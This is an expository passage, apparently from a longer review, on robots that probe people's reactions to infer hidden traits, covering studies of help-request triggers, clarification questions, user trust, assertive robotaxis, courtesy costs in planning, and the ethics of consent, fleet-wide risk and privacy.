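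Yuan and colleagues assume that the robot can foresee whether it will carry out its choice, instead of assuming that it can carry it out. They assume that the predicted outcomes are accurate and the descriptions correct. The world model was less reliable in the peg task and in simulation, where success depends on precise contact between objects, and the robot fell slightly short of its target in both.

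### Learning when to call for help

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, written as a long string of symbols, instead of choosing from written options. Small errors can build up over the string without any single bad decision. In *INSIGHT* (2025), Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald looked for signs of trouble in the model's uncertainty about each symbol. The robot mostly needs help with failing movements, but it faces the same decision about when to interrupt someone.

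The researchers recorded 160 attempts at four toy-kitchen tasks, such as lifting a carrot, and marked every step where the robot was making no progress and needed help. They then trained a small neural network to predict those marks from the pattern of uncertainty across each step. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set a threshold on one overall measure of uncertainty, calibrated to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. They tested both methods on another 469 attempts with moved or unfamiliar objects.

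| Conditions | Method | Steps needing help that it caught | Requests that were justified | Overall accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Learned trigger | 78% | 80% | 89% | 0.78 |
| Same as in training | Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Changed | Learned trigger | 43% | 73% | 69% | 0.53 |
| Changed | Conformal threshold | 75% | 45% | 50% | 0.56 |

F1 combines the first two percentages into one score that is high only when both are. Under familiar conditions, the learned trigger did far better. The conformal threshold met its guarantee, missing 18% of the steps that needed help, but two-thirds of its requests were unjustified. The averages imply that about 27% of all steps needed help and that the threshold flagged nearly 70% of all steps, so it did hardly better than asking at random at the same rate.

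This weakness comes more from the uncertainty measure than from conformal prediction, which can only be as selective as the score it is given. The learned trigger also had an advantage because it used the whole pattern of uncertainty, while the threshold used only a single number. Karli and colleagues didn't test conformal prediction on the trigger's own output, which would have combined a better signal with a guaranteed limit on how often the robot fails to ask for help it needs.

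Under changed conditions the guarantee no longer applied, and the threshold missed 25% of the steps that needed help, above its limit of 20%. The learned trigger missed 57%. A conformal threshold calibrated only on whether each whole attempt had succeeded missed 24% under familiar conditions and 90% under changed ones.

### Models that answer when they should ask

Without calibration, general-purpose models rarely decline to answer. To measure how often a robot should decline, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, showed 50 people videos of homes and had them write questions for a robot there. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked information the robot would need to answer them.

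The team then built a benchmark of 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and 1,636 that it could answer. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false assumption, such as asking about a teddy bear that isn't there. Others require the robot to open a box, depend on taste, or ask for facts that the video doesn't contain. The questions most similar to the two-bowl example have an unclear reference, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a room with several white cabinets.

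People declined 91% of the questions they should have declined, while the best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 43%. When the question contained an unclear reference, people declined 89% of the time, Gemini 4%, and the best of the six models on these questions 11%. The models usually picked one of the cabinets and answered. When a simulated robot had to explore to find the answer, unclear questions reduced the share of runs in which it reached its target from 77% to 61% and made it process over 40% more images.

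Telling a model that it may decline makes it decline more often but does little to improve its choice of which questions to decline. With such a prompt, one model went from declining 29% of the unanswerable questions to 76%, but it also declined so many answerable ones that its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. A model trained on examples declined 83% with few false alarms, but mostly because it had learned which words tend to appear in unanswerable questions. It did just as well when the researchers swapped its images for random ones, and so did a model trained on the text alone. Relying on wording can't work in a real home, where "What is on the white cabinet?" is answerable if there is only one white cabinet.

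Declining to answer is easier than asking a useful question. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied how often models ask for clarification, using an on-screen puzzle without a robot. A person who could see the finished pattern told a model which of 24 similar pieces to place. Given the images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. In the recorded games, GPT-4.1 placed the right piece only 53% of the time, although the probabilities behind its choices implied 97% confidence.

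When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, it gave much more realistic answers, averaging 55% for the piece it had placed. Across the models, the entropy of these stated beliefs rose from about 1.9 to 4.0 bits as instructions went from very detailed to vague, while errors rose from 0% to 77%. Adding pieces similar to the right one raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely raised entropy. The models often moved their confidence from the right piece to a single look-alike instead of dividing it among the candidates.

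This is a serious problem for any robot that uses its own confidence to decide whether to ask for help. A conformal threshold calibrated on a mixture of scenes could still meet its target on average, but it would exclude the right object too often in scenes full of look-alikes, where a person's instruction is most likely to be ambiguous.

The person giving the instructions may not catch the mistake either. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle and asked what they would do next. People who saw only the model's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements and 79% of its right ones, so the messages did not help them tell the two apart. When the model's message described the piece it had placed, people accepted 57% of the wrong placements. When the researchers also added expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong placements, people accepted 36%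 of the wrong ones and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

The researchers knew which placements were wrong, so they could assign those doubts accurately. When the doubts were based on the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted 50% of the wrong placements and only 60% of the right ones.

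## How people react to being tested by a robot

Most studies of probing measure what the robot learned, not how the person felt. Sadigh and colleagues had eight drivers meet a car that braked in front of them and edged into their lane, but reported only what the drivers did and what the car inferred. Studies of probing could use the questions from *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026), in which people rated whether an assistive robot had invaded their personal space, interrupted them unnecessarily, respected their autonomy or intervened at a bad moment.

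A few studies asked people about a robot that was testing them. The rest of the evidence comes from robots that did something similar, such as making a detour to gather information or moving sideways to request a gap. People seem to react better when they understand the purpose, when the movement is gentle and when they can refuse. This pattern comes from comparing separate studies, since no single study varied all three.

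### People who didn't know a robot was probing them

In the crowd game built by Ji and colleagues, four of the 20 adults said that another dot had behaved unacceptably. The researchers asked nothing else about comfort, and they treat the other 16 answers as proof that their method keeps people comfortable.

These answers are weak evidence of how people react to being tested by a robot. The players didn't know that one of the dots might be a robot, so they were judging the crowd rather than a test. Without a passive robot for comparison, it's unclear whether the four complaints were about probing. With only 20 people, the true share who would complain could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. In the study with autistic players, the researchers saw no outbursts or impatience, but they had made the robot less forward.

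When Ji and colleagues asked the adults in the game to work out another dot's personality by moving around it, all of them approached the dot, and 40% caused more than three collisions in 50 seconds. People evidently find it natural to move closer and watch the reaction, at least in a game where collisions hurt nobody.

### A robot arm that tests whether its user will give way

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) measured trust more carefully in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*. Fifty-one people used a joystick to guide a robot arm as it cleared two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice, as if the first were too heavy. The hidden state was the person's adaptability, the probability that they would switch to the robot's goal when it differed from their own.

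The robot arm first moves straight ahead while the user pushes the joystick toward the bottle they prefer. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, call this movement of the arm an information-seeking action. If the user stops pushing sideways and follows the arm, it leads them to the better bottle. If the user keeps pushing, the arm goes to the bottle they prefer.

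The planner's rewards keep the test short. It gets 11 units for the better bottle and 10 for the other, but loses 0.32 units for each step of open disagreement with the user, so about three such steps cancel the better bottle's advantage. Moving straight ahead loses only about half as much per step, because the user can't yet tell which bottle the arm is heading for.

Sixteen people used the testing arm, 17 used an arm that always followed their preference, and 18 used one that always went to the better bottle. The testing arm scored 3.94 out of 5 for trust, which was significantly higher than the score for the arm that always went to the better bottle (p = 0.010) but not significantly different from the score for the arm that always followed people's preference. Nine of the 16 people who used the testing arm took the better bottle on the last of their three attempts.

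This is the best evidence that a probe need not damage trust, but it is limited. Given the reported scatter in the ratings, a study with groups this small would probably have missed a real drop of half a point. The researchers had told people in the testing and obedient groups that the robot "has a mind of its own", but they describe no such warning for the group whose arm never gave way, so some of that arm's low score may reflect surprise. People also rated the whole session, including the help they received, rather than just the opening movement. A slow arm that hesitates between two bottles is a much milder test than a car that brakes in front of someone.

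### Whether people understand the purpose

A probe can look like a mistake to someone who doesn't know its purpose. *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions* (Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2020) reports on a related case, using three online surveys with 264 people. Participants watched videos in which a user asked a small wheeled robot to check the contents of a numbered box. In some videos the robot also looked into a box that nobody had mentioned. Like a probing robot, it used someone else's time to gather information. But it was testing boxes rather than people, and the participants only watched.

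In the first survey of 72 people, the robot that went straight to the requested box scored 4.30 out of 5 for competence. Robots that made a detour to check another box scored between 3.46 and 3.67, whether that box was near or far and whether they checked it before or after the requested one. People also found these robots more intrusive and liked them less. In the second survey, also of 72 people, a robot that made a detour scored 3.79 if the user's next request was for the box it had already checked, and 3.56 if the detour brought no visible benefit.

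The third survey, of 120 people, tested what the robot could say about the detour afterwards.

| What the robot did | Competence (out of 5) | Share of the loss repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Made no detour | 4.36 | – |
| Made a detour and didn't mention it | 3.42 | 0% |
| Reported what was in the extra box | 3.53 | 12% |
| Said it had checked the extra box because it was curious, without reporting the contents | 3.58 | 17% |
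| Said it had checked the extra box because it thought this would be useful to know, without reporting the contents | 3.76 | 36% |

Simply reporting the extra information did not significantly improve the rating. The explanation about usefulness worked better than the one about curiosity and made the robot seem less intrusive, probably because it gave the user a share in the benefit. Even so, it reversed only about a third of the drop in the rating.

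An explanation that people can't check may not help. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), 151 people worked online with a robot, shown in videos, to carry a table out of a room. When someone tried to turn the table the wrong way, the robot resisted and the table stayed still. The robot used the person's next choice to estimate how willing they were to adapt. One version of the robot stayed silent, one could tell the person which way to turn the table, and one could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task."

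With the silent robot, 60% of people switched to its plan. Everyone switched with the robot that gave instructions, and its trust ratings were within half a point out of 5 of the silent robot's. The robot that claimed to know best persuaded 79%, which was not significantly more than the silent one. The researchers could not establish whether this robot kept people's trust, but one person wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me."

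In a follow-up with 52 people, removing "I think" made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people doubted the claim because nothing they could see supported it. The robot had a good reason but never explained that its forward camera could see the door only if the table turned the right way.

People may also tolerate more requests when they know the purpose and notice the result. In the experiment by Mannem and colleagues, people rated a robot as less helpful when it kept asking where they were walking, but their answers had no visible effect. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), 30 people each did about 40 handovers to tune how a robot passed them objects. They knew what the trials were for and could feel the result. They rated the workload at only 2.68 out of 7, although tuning the height alone took more than two minutes. The two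 studies used different tasks and ratings, and neither varied the number of requests to find when people lose patience.

When a car nudges toward another to test how its driver reacts, that driver usually gets no explanation. In a merging study, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers described some vehicles as aggressive or hard to read and were frustrated by automated cars whose intentions were unclear. They could form these judgments from a car's driving style alone, without knowing it was automated.

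### How abrupt the movement is

The closest match to the nudging car is a virtual-reality experiment, *Coming In!* (Lee, Britten and colleagues, 2023). Fourteen licensed drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself through dense city traffic, while an automated car in the next lane requested a gap in one of four ways. The drivers pressed a button if they wanted to let it in.

| What the other car did | Share who let it in | Reaction |
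|---|---|---|
| Moved 0.75 metres sideways toward their lane | 100% | Clearest request, but also the most aggressive |
| Used its turn signal alone | 53.8% | Less aggressive, but people were less willing to make room |
| Tilted its body by 2.5 degrees | 46.1% | More comfortable, but a poor sign of what it wanted |
| Drove level with the gap and matched its speed | 46.1% | More comfortable, but some people missed the request |
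| Drove straight on | 0% | No request to react to |

The sideways movement made one participant angry, because the gap was too small, and made others feel unsafe. The anger is understandable, because the gap was only 20 metres long. A car about 4.6 metres long in the middle of it would have had less than 8 metres in front and behind, a distance the traffic, moving at 12 metres per second, covered in about two thirds of a second.

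The car made the same movements whatever the participant did, so it was requesting a gap rather than testing anyone, but the results still matter for probing. Everyone made room for the movement that people found most aggressive, so it would have been useless as a test of willingness to yield, at least among these participants. The sample was too small to rule out that as many as one driver in five would refuse. About half the participants made room in response to the turn signal, but those who didn't may have been unwilling or may not have understood it.

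A smaller sideways movement, signalled in advance, might cause less offence. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared movements of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 metres, in which drivers rated the half-metre movement as the most cooperative. They chose 0.75 metres because it was easier to see. They also switched on the turn signal only after the car had moved, although earlier work had found that drivers see an early signal as more cooperative. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people disliked sideways movement in general or a large movement without warning. Human drivers commonly begin a lane change by moving toward the lane, so sideways movement is familiar.

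The start of the movement seems to matter too. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), people in a driving simulator judged cars that cut in ahead of them. A sudden, drastic turn of the wheel at the start felt unnatural, while a sideways movement that sped up and then slowed down felt more human. Cars also seemed less human when they slowed down while crossing the lane marking. This could be a problem for a probing car, which may hesitate at the line to see what the other driver does. But a car can seem human and still be uncomfortable to drive beside, for example if it drives like an aggressive human.

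*Integrating Perceptions* (2025) measured people's sense of safety more directly. Participants who found a robot calming and predictable also felt safer, and their sense of safety stayed about the same over repeated trials. The link is a correlation, so people may have called the robot predictable because they already felt safe. If the sense of safety is just as stable when a robot probes people, those who find a nudge unsettling may not get used to it.

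### Whether people can refuse

One participant in the lane-change experiment said she would make room more often for an automated car because it "won't be able to recognize that I don't want to". She would yield only because she thought refusing would not work. A robot that took her response as a sign that she was cooperative by nature would have misread her, and she would have had little reason to feel she had a choice.

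Assistive robots can let people choose when to reveal more about their intent. Users of Gopinath and Argall's robotic arm decided when to request a more revealing control mode, and could leave it with another press. The researchers told them beforehand that the switch would help the robot work out their goal.

A robot that makes the first move can also let the person refuse. In *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026), 30 people aged 20 to 64 carried an object to one of four places in a room, where a robot would come to meet them. A reactive version of the robot followed the person's current position, and an anticipatory version headed for where it predicted the person would be in 2.5 seconds. A proactive version steered partly toward the place nearest to the robot, to suggest that the person go there instead. Each person did four trials with each version.

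The robot moves proactively mainly to steer the person toward a particular place, but it also uses their response to decide what to do next. In 54% of trials that ended at the two places nearer the robot, the person had set off toward another place and switched without the robot speaking. In 30%, the robot changed course to meet the person where they were already heading. In the other 16%, it slowed down and asked which place they preferred.

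Ratings of perceived safety did not differ significantly between the three versions. The proactive trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average, yet people rated the robot's speed as equally appropriate. They also rated the proactive robot higher for proposing good solutions. One participant first thought it was going to the wrong place, then realized it was "guiding me by its movements".

These results are encouraging, but the test was very gentle. The robot started five metres away and never moved faster than 0.35 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace. The team calculated that 30 people were enough to detect only fairly large differences, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of perceived safety. It also had no version in which the robot pushed just as hard but never gave way, so it can't show how much the chance to refuse contributed to the results.

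### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Outside the laboratory, many people have watched automated cars become less polite. Cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used to let others go first nearly every time. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that by December 2025 the cars in San Francisco had started to change lanes more readily, move off promptly and take their turn at junctions. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a busy city because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

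Waymo has not described the change to more assertive driving as a way to learn about other drivers, and Ludwick explained it in terms of traffic flow. The public's reaction is therefore evidence about assertive driving rather than probing, though a probing car would often look similar.

People had mixed reactions to the new driving style of Waymo's cars. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, used to avoid taking them downtown because they got stuck. She now finds them at least as good as a human driver, though they sometimes pass alarmingly close to other vehicles. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, preferred the old style. He was "taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had cleared the front of it on a crossing. Cossette Drossler doesn't want to wait behind a car that stops fully on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when a rolling stop is safe. Waymo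 says its cars are designed to stop completely.

These views come from people a reporter interviewed, so they don't show how common each reaction is. Waymo reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but this figure covers driving in five cities and doesn't isolate the effect of the new style. In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley said some people prefer a Waymo beside them because they know it isn't looking at a phone.

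Timid driving still annoys some people. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader described cars that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. A car that stops in the road for no visible reason can be as hard to understand as one that pushes in.

Passengers have even less control than the drivers around them. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described a couple who became frightened on a freeway ride and pressed the support button, but got no answer until the car had left the freeway on its own. Weeks later, Waymo recalled the software on some cars because they had entered freeway construction zones. A passenger in a car that nudges toward its neighbours would likewise be exposed to the risk of a test they had not chosen and might not be able to stop, although the reported incident did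 not involve probing.

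## Counting what a probe costs the person

The value of information counts only the robot's own gains and losses, so it stays the same even if a probe makes another driver brake in alarm. In the yielding-driver example, with a penalty of 3 units for waiting, a drift toward the lane line is worth 0.5 units to the robot. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 units in time and risk by drifting, and the other driver loses 0.6 units in braking and unease. A planner that minimizes only the robot's losses will always drift in this case, because the robot comes out 0.4 units ahead, even though the two of them together are 0.2 units worse off.

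A penalty for getting too close doesn't solve the problem, because a driver who brakes hard restores the distance between the cars, and the planner then counts the probe as safe.

Considerate drivers bear most of the loss because only yielders respond to the drift, which makes them 50 percentage points more likely to slow. If a driver loses 2 units by slowing and every driver loses 0.1 units from the unease the drift causes, a yielder loses 1.1 units on average and a non-yielder 0.1, for an overall average of 0.6. After one slow response, the robot's estimated probability that the driver is a yielder is 0.8. The driver would therefore lose 0.9 units on average from a second drift, which is more than the 0.64 units it is worth to the robot.

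### The courtesy cost

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed adding the other driver's loss to the robot's objective. Cars that only predict people and keep out of their way tend to be too timid, they observed, but cars that plan around people's reactions cut in and inch forward to go first. Their planner minimizes

C = C_self + λ · C_court

C_court = max{0, C_H(u_R, u_H) − C_alt}

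C_self is the robot's own cost. C_H is the other driver's cost, given what both cars do, and C_alt is the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative situation. The courtesy cost is the amount by which C_H exceeds C_alt, and λ is its weight. Because the formula counts only an increase, it doesn't penalize the robot for inconvenience it didn't cause. It also doesn't reward the robot for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base that choice on evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. In the yielding example, any λ above two thirds stops the drift.

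In a one-tenth-scale simulation, a selfish car merged into a small gap and forced the driver behind it to brake. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the driver could keep a steady speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind the driver instead.

With a high weight on courtesy, the car backed up to block a car behind it before using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. This let an oncoming driver get through undisturbed, but the car was courteous only to that driver. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior may not be practical on real roads and that being courteous to many people at once is an open problem.

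*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) counts the effects on everyone, but for choosing routes rather than for probing. It penalizes each automated car for the travel time that car adds to all other vehicles, compared with a simulation without it. The sum has no floor at zero, so time saved for one driver can cancel a delay to another. If applied to probes, a rule like this would let a car alarm one person if enough others benefited.

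The courteous planner is poorly suited to probing for two reasons. It assumes that the robot already knows the other driver's cost function, but a probing robot is uncertain about that function and would have to average over its belief, as in the figures of 1.1 and 0.1 above. The planner also looks only one second ahead, so it does not account for a fright that lasts longer.

### Compared with what, and who decides

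The courtesy cost depends on which alternative the robot car's behavior is compared with. Sun and colleagues tried three: the robot car isn't on the road, it does whatever suits the driver best, or it carries on as before. In the lane change, all three lead to the same result because the driver just wants to keep a steady speed. They differ when a driver wants to turn right and the robot car is approaching from the left. Under either of the first two alternatives, the driver could turn at once, so the robot car would incur a high courtesy cost by going first, and it slows down. Under the third, the driver would have to slow down anyway, so the robot car incurs no courtesy cost by going first, and it does.

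A gradual probe can seem to have no courtesy cost if it is compared with the car continuing its current action. That baseline repeats the car's latest control, so it changes each time the car replans, which is every tenth of a second. Once the car has begun to drift, continuing means drifting further, and the rest of the drift adds no courtesy cost. Designers could avoid this by comparing the probe with what the car was doing before the probe began. Comparing it with an entirely helpful car overstates the courtesy cost, because even a car that stays in its lane incurs one whenever it could have moved aside.

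Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive courteously, using 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway. They fitted one model with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of the lane changes, then tested both on the other 53. The model with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind, which suggests that people consider the trouble they cause. But a driver who leaves a large gap may also be protecting their own car. The model without courtesy had only one simple safety feature, so a better model of self-interest might fit equally well.

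Even a perfect fit to human driving would not settle what λ should be. Sun and colleagues say λ is difficult to set, and point out that copying people yields a model of how they drive, which may not be how we want cars to drive. They suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than people, particularly when nobody is on board.

Whoever sets the weight λ decides how much inconvenience other people must put up with. Respondents to a consultation published by the Scottish Law Commission disagreed about who should set the ethics policies of automated cars. Many wanted the government to do it. The National Franchised Dealers Association preferred to rely on competition, while Transport Systems Catapult feared that manufacturers would compete by, for example, making cars that cut in more aggressively to save time. Competition seems a poor way to set λ, because the driver being nudged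 is not the customer.

### The argument from consent

A courtesy cost treats a person's unease as a price that a large enough gain can outweigh. Someone might object to probing even when the sum comes out positive, on these grounds:

- A probe exposes a person to risk or unease.
- The person has not agreed to it and often cannot refuse.
- Imposing on people in order to learn about them needs a better reason than one's own convenience.

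If all three are true, a car should not probe a driver just to merge sooner.

One defense of these risks is that human drivers take them too. The Scottish Law Commission notes that a driver with right of way might edge forward through people crossing the road. It asks whether an automated car should ever drive toward a pedestrian who, by not moving, would risk being touched and possibly injured. It also says that edging forward would be unacceptable if the people in the road were surrounding a casualty. A human driver would probably understand that scene, but an automated car might not. Custom therefore partly justifies a robot's small, familiar movements in ordinary traffic, but it offers less justification for movements that are safe only if the driver understands the scene, and almost no justification for braking in front of someone to find out whether they are looking.

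Whether people have agreed depends on what counts as consent. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies legal categories of consent to robots. Actual consent is a person's real willingness, which they may show through words or conduct. Apparent consent exists when the other party reasonably believes the person is willing, even if they aren't. Presumed consent covers acts the person would have agreed to if asked, such as a stranger tapping them on the shoulder to ask for directions.

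A gentle nudge is like that tap because both briefly impose on someone to get information. But Sarathy and colleagues say that presumed consent has to meet a high standard, such as showing that the contact was minor and customary. The driver's response doesn't count as consent either, because consent has to be voluntary, and someone who slows for a drifting car is choosing braking over a possible collision.

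A practical objection to requiring consent is that nobody can ask everyone. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports on cleaning robots filmed among hundreds of passers-by at an airport, where the researchers found it unfeasible to get everyone's consent to the recording. For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), which studied robotic trash barrels, an ethics board waived the usual requirements because the risk was minimal, and the researchers asked people who had interacted with a barrel for consent afterwards. Both studies support a lower standard for harmless encounters, which would not cover a car moving toward another car at speed.

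In *Experiments and Consent*, the blogger jefftk doubts that consent is the normal standard, because organizations outside medicine and academia routinely experiment on people without asking, such as when online companies test different versions of their services on users. But drivers in heavy traffic can't get away from a robot car testing their reactions as easily as users can leave a website they dislike.

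Telling people more would help only partly. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that robots that imitate social behaviour trigger instincts that people find hard to override even when they know better. They cite an experiment in which people doing a tedious task knew they could stop at any time, yet nearly half carried on when a robot pressed them to. A label on an automated car would tell other drivers that the car is automated, but not that it is testing them.

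### What would justify a probe

People can demand a better reason than convenience for being put at risk without claiming a right to be free of all risk. Such a right would forbid nearly everything, because almost everything anyone does puts others at some risk. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) defends a right not to face risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, alongside a limited right to act in ways that put others at risk. The question is then which reasons are sufficient.

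Sometimes the person gains from being understood. For example, an assistive arm may move to make its user's next command clearer so that it can bring the right cup. A driver whom a merging car probes usually gets no such benefit.

A stronger reason is that failing to probe may lead to worse mistakes. Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015) makes a similar point about company bosses who avoid experimenting on their employees and instead apply an untested policy to everyone, based on intuition. A car that never probes must still decide whether to merge, and it may guess wrong.

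The yielding example shows when this defence works. The 0.6 units covered only the drift, not the merge that may follow. Suppose that merging beside a driver who won't yield means a loss of 10 units for that driver, the same as for the robot.

| Penalty for waiting | Robot's choice without the drift | Robot's gain from drifting | Other driver's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wait | 0.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
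| 7 | Merge | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

In both rows, if the robot drifts first, it merges only if the driver slows, which leaves a 10% chance of merging beside a driver who won't yield. Without the drift, that chance is zero if the robot waits and 50% if it merges. The drift therefore puts the other driver at more risk when the robot would otherwise have waited and at less risk when it would otherwise have merged, though the robot gains the same amount in both cases.

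Any probe can look considerate when compared with a reckless alternative, so the lower row needs a stricter test. A robot that gave the driver's losses the same weight as its own would wait rather than merge on even odds, for a combined loss of 7 units. Drifting first would reduce that to 6.2 units, so the probe is justified even against this alternative. With a waiting penalty of 3, the same robot would wait however the driver responded, so drifting would be pointless.

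### One probe repeated by a fleet

A human driver who nudges too boldly bothers a few people a day, but when a company programs every car to do the same, a tiny risk to each driver adds up to a predictable number of accidents. If 1,000 cars each make 20 probes a day and one probe in a million ends in contact, the company can expect about seven contacts a year.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* is about what people owe the victims of risky practices that benefit society. The question applies here because the company, unlike an individual driver, can estimate the number of victims in advance and set money aside for them.

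Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that systems that experiment on people autonomously raise ethical questions of their own, and named transportation as an area of concern. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) borrow safeguards from medical research: better informed consent, keeping existing protections in place during a test, and reporting harmful events. Their example of a missing protection is the built-in emergency braking that Uber had disabled on the test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

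The last two safeguards were proposed for testing unfinished technology, whereas a probe tests the person, but they are easy to apply to probes. A car can keep its safety filter on while it probes, and its operator can report how often probes make people brake hard. The operator can then correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

Repeated probing may also burden some people more than others. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some groups of patients may suffer more than their share of the bad results when an algorithm tries treatments to learn. For a fleet of probing cars, those groups would include drivers who tend to yield and people who live on busy routes. The fleet could spare them by remembering how each driver responded last time, but it would then have to recognize individuals and keep records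 of their behaviour.

### Traits a person did not choose to reveal

A driver can forget a car's nudge a minute later, but the car may keep a record of what it inferred. This is more serious when the hidden state is sensitive. In the crowd game that Ji and colleagues used to compare autistic and neurotypical players, two autistic players rarely avoided others, and their guardians confirmed that they behave the same way in real life. Another autistic player kept to the edges of the screen, much as he walks along walls.

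Those players or their guardians had agreed to take part in a study. In a shopping centre, a robot could draw out the same behaviour from people who hadn't agreed to it. Even people who choose not to mention a diagnosis can hardly avoid reacting when a robot steps into their path. The robot could also mislabel people. If it flagged 90% of autistic people and 10% of everyone else in a crowd where 2% were autistic, fewer than one in six of the people it flagged would be autistic, and the others would have no chance to correct the record.

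*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes how harmless pieces of data can add up to an intrusive profile, and how a person's formal consent may not cover later inferences and reuse. It adds that a robot's visible behaviour can reveal something about a person to others. For example, if a robot in a waiting room kept unusually far from one person, everybody there might wonder why. In interviews for *Is it always watching?* (2025), a few people worried about what a home robot could infer. One already found it "a little bit creepy" that Google knew things she had never told it.

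Consent is hardest to obtain from the people most exposed. Berzuk and colleagues consider a social robot for an autistic child. The parents may have to accept the maker's terms or go without the robot, and the child is unlikely to understand what it can record. The researchers conclude that informed consent may be "merely a convenient legal fiction" in such cases.

Ji and colleagues suggest keeping only aggregate data about the crowd. In a simulation with 100 people, their robot sorted everyone into three personality types and kept only the share of each type. This limits what can leak later, but the robot still has to classify each person first, and it needs those classifications to choose whom to probe next. Inferring less would protect people better. A robot that only needs to predict whether someone will step aside in the next two seconds can estimate just that and delete the estimate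 afterward.

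## Probes that change or misread what they measure

A robot needs to interpret a driver's reaction correctly before using it to record how they drive or to decide to merge. It can misread even people who aren't trying to mislead it, because its model of their reactions may be wrong, the probe may change the hidden state it is meant to measure, or people may respond to what the probe seems to signal.

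### A startled driver who looks cooperative

In the yielding-driver example, the robot assumes that a non-yielder slows for a drift with probability 0.2. Suppose the drift startles people, so that non-yielders actually slow with probability 0.6 and then close the gap again. Yielders still slow with probability 0.8, and waiting carries a penalty of 3 units.

| | What the robot expects | What really happens |
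|---|---|---|
| Chance that the driver slows | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a yielder after slowing | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Average penalty for merging after the driver slows | 2 | 4.3 |
| Overall expected penalty, including waiting when the driver keeps speed | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Merging makes sense only above a probability of 0.7, so the robot merges when it should wait. Without probing, it would have lost only 3 units. The drift seemed to be worth 0.5 units but loses 0.9.

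More probing makes the robot more confident without making it much more accurate. After three slow responses in a row, its belief is 0.98, but the evidence supports only 0.70.

### Lowering confidence when behaviour fits no hypothesis

One remedy is for the robot to estimate how well its model explains the person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses β, the reliability number in the noisily rational model, as this measure. The robot assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after each of the person's movements. If no known goal explains what the person does, low values of β become more probable and the robot's predictions spread out.

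Suppose a step toward a known goal is worth 2 units more to a walker than a step to the side. The walker steps aside 2% of the time if β = 2 and 45% of the time if β = 0.1. If a robot is 90% sure that β is 2 rather than 0.1, seeing one sideways step lowers its confidence to 26%. Its estimate of the chance that the next step will be sideways rises from 6% to 34%.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter crossing the same room. In one set of walks, people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that inferred β, its confidence in its model of human motion, generally kept further away from people than robots with a fixed high or low β, and still reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal the robot didn't know about, it kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds faster.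 When the model was complete, all three did about equally well.

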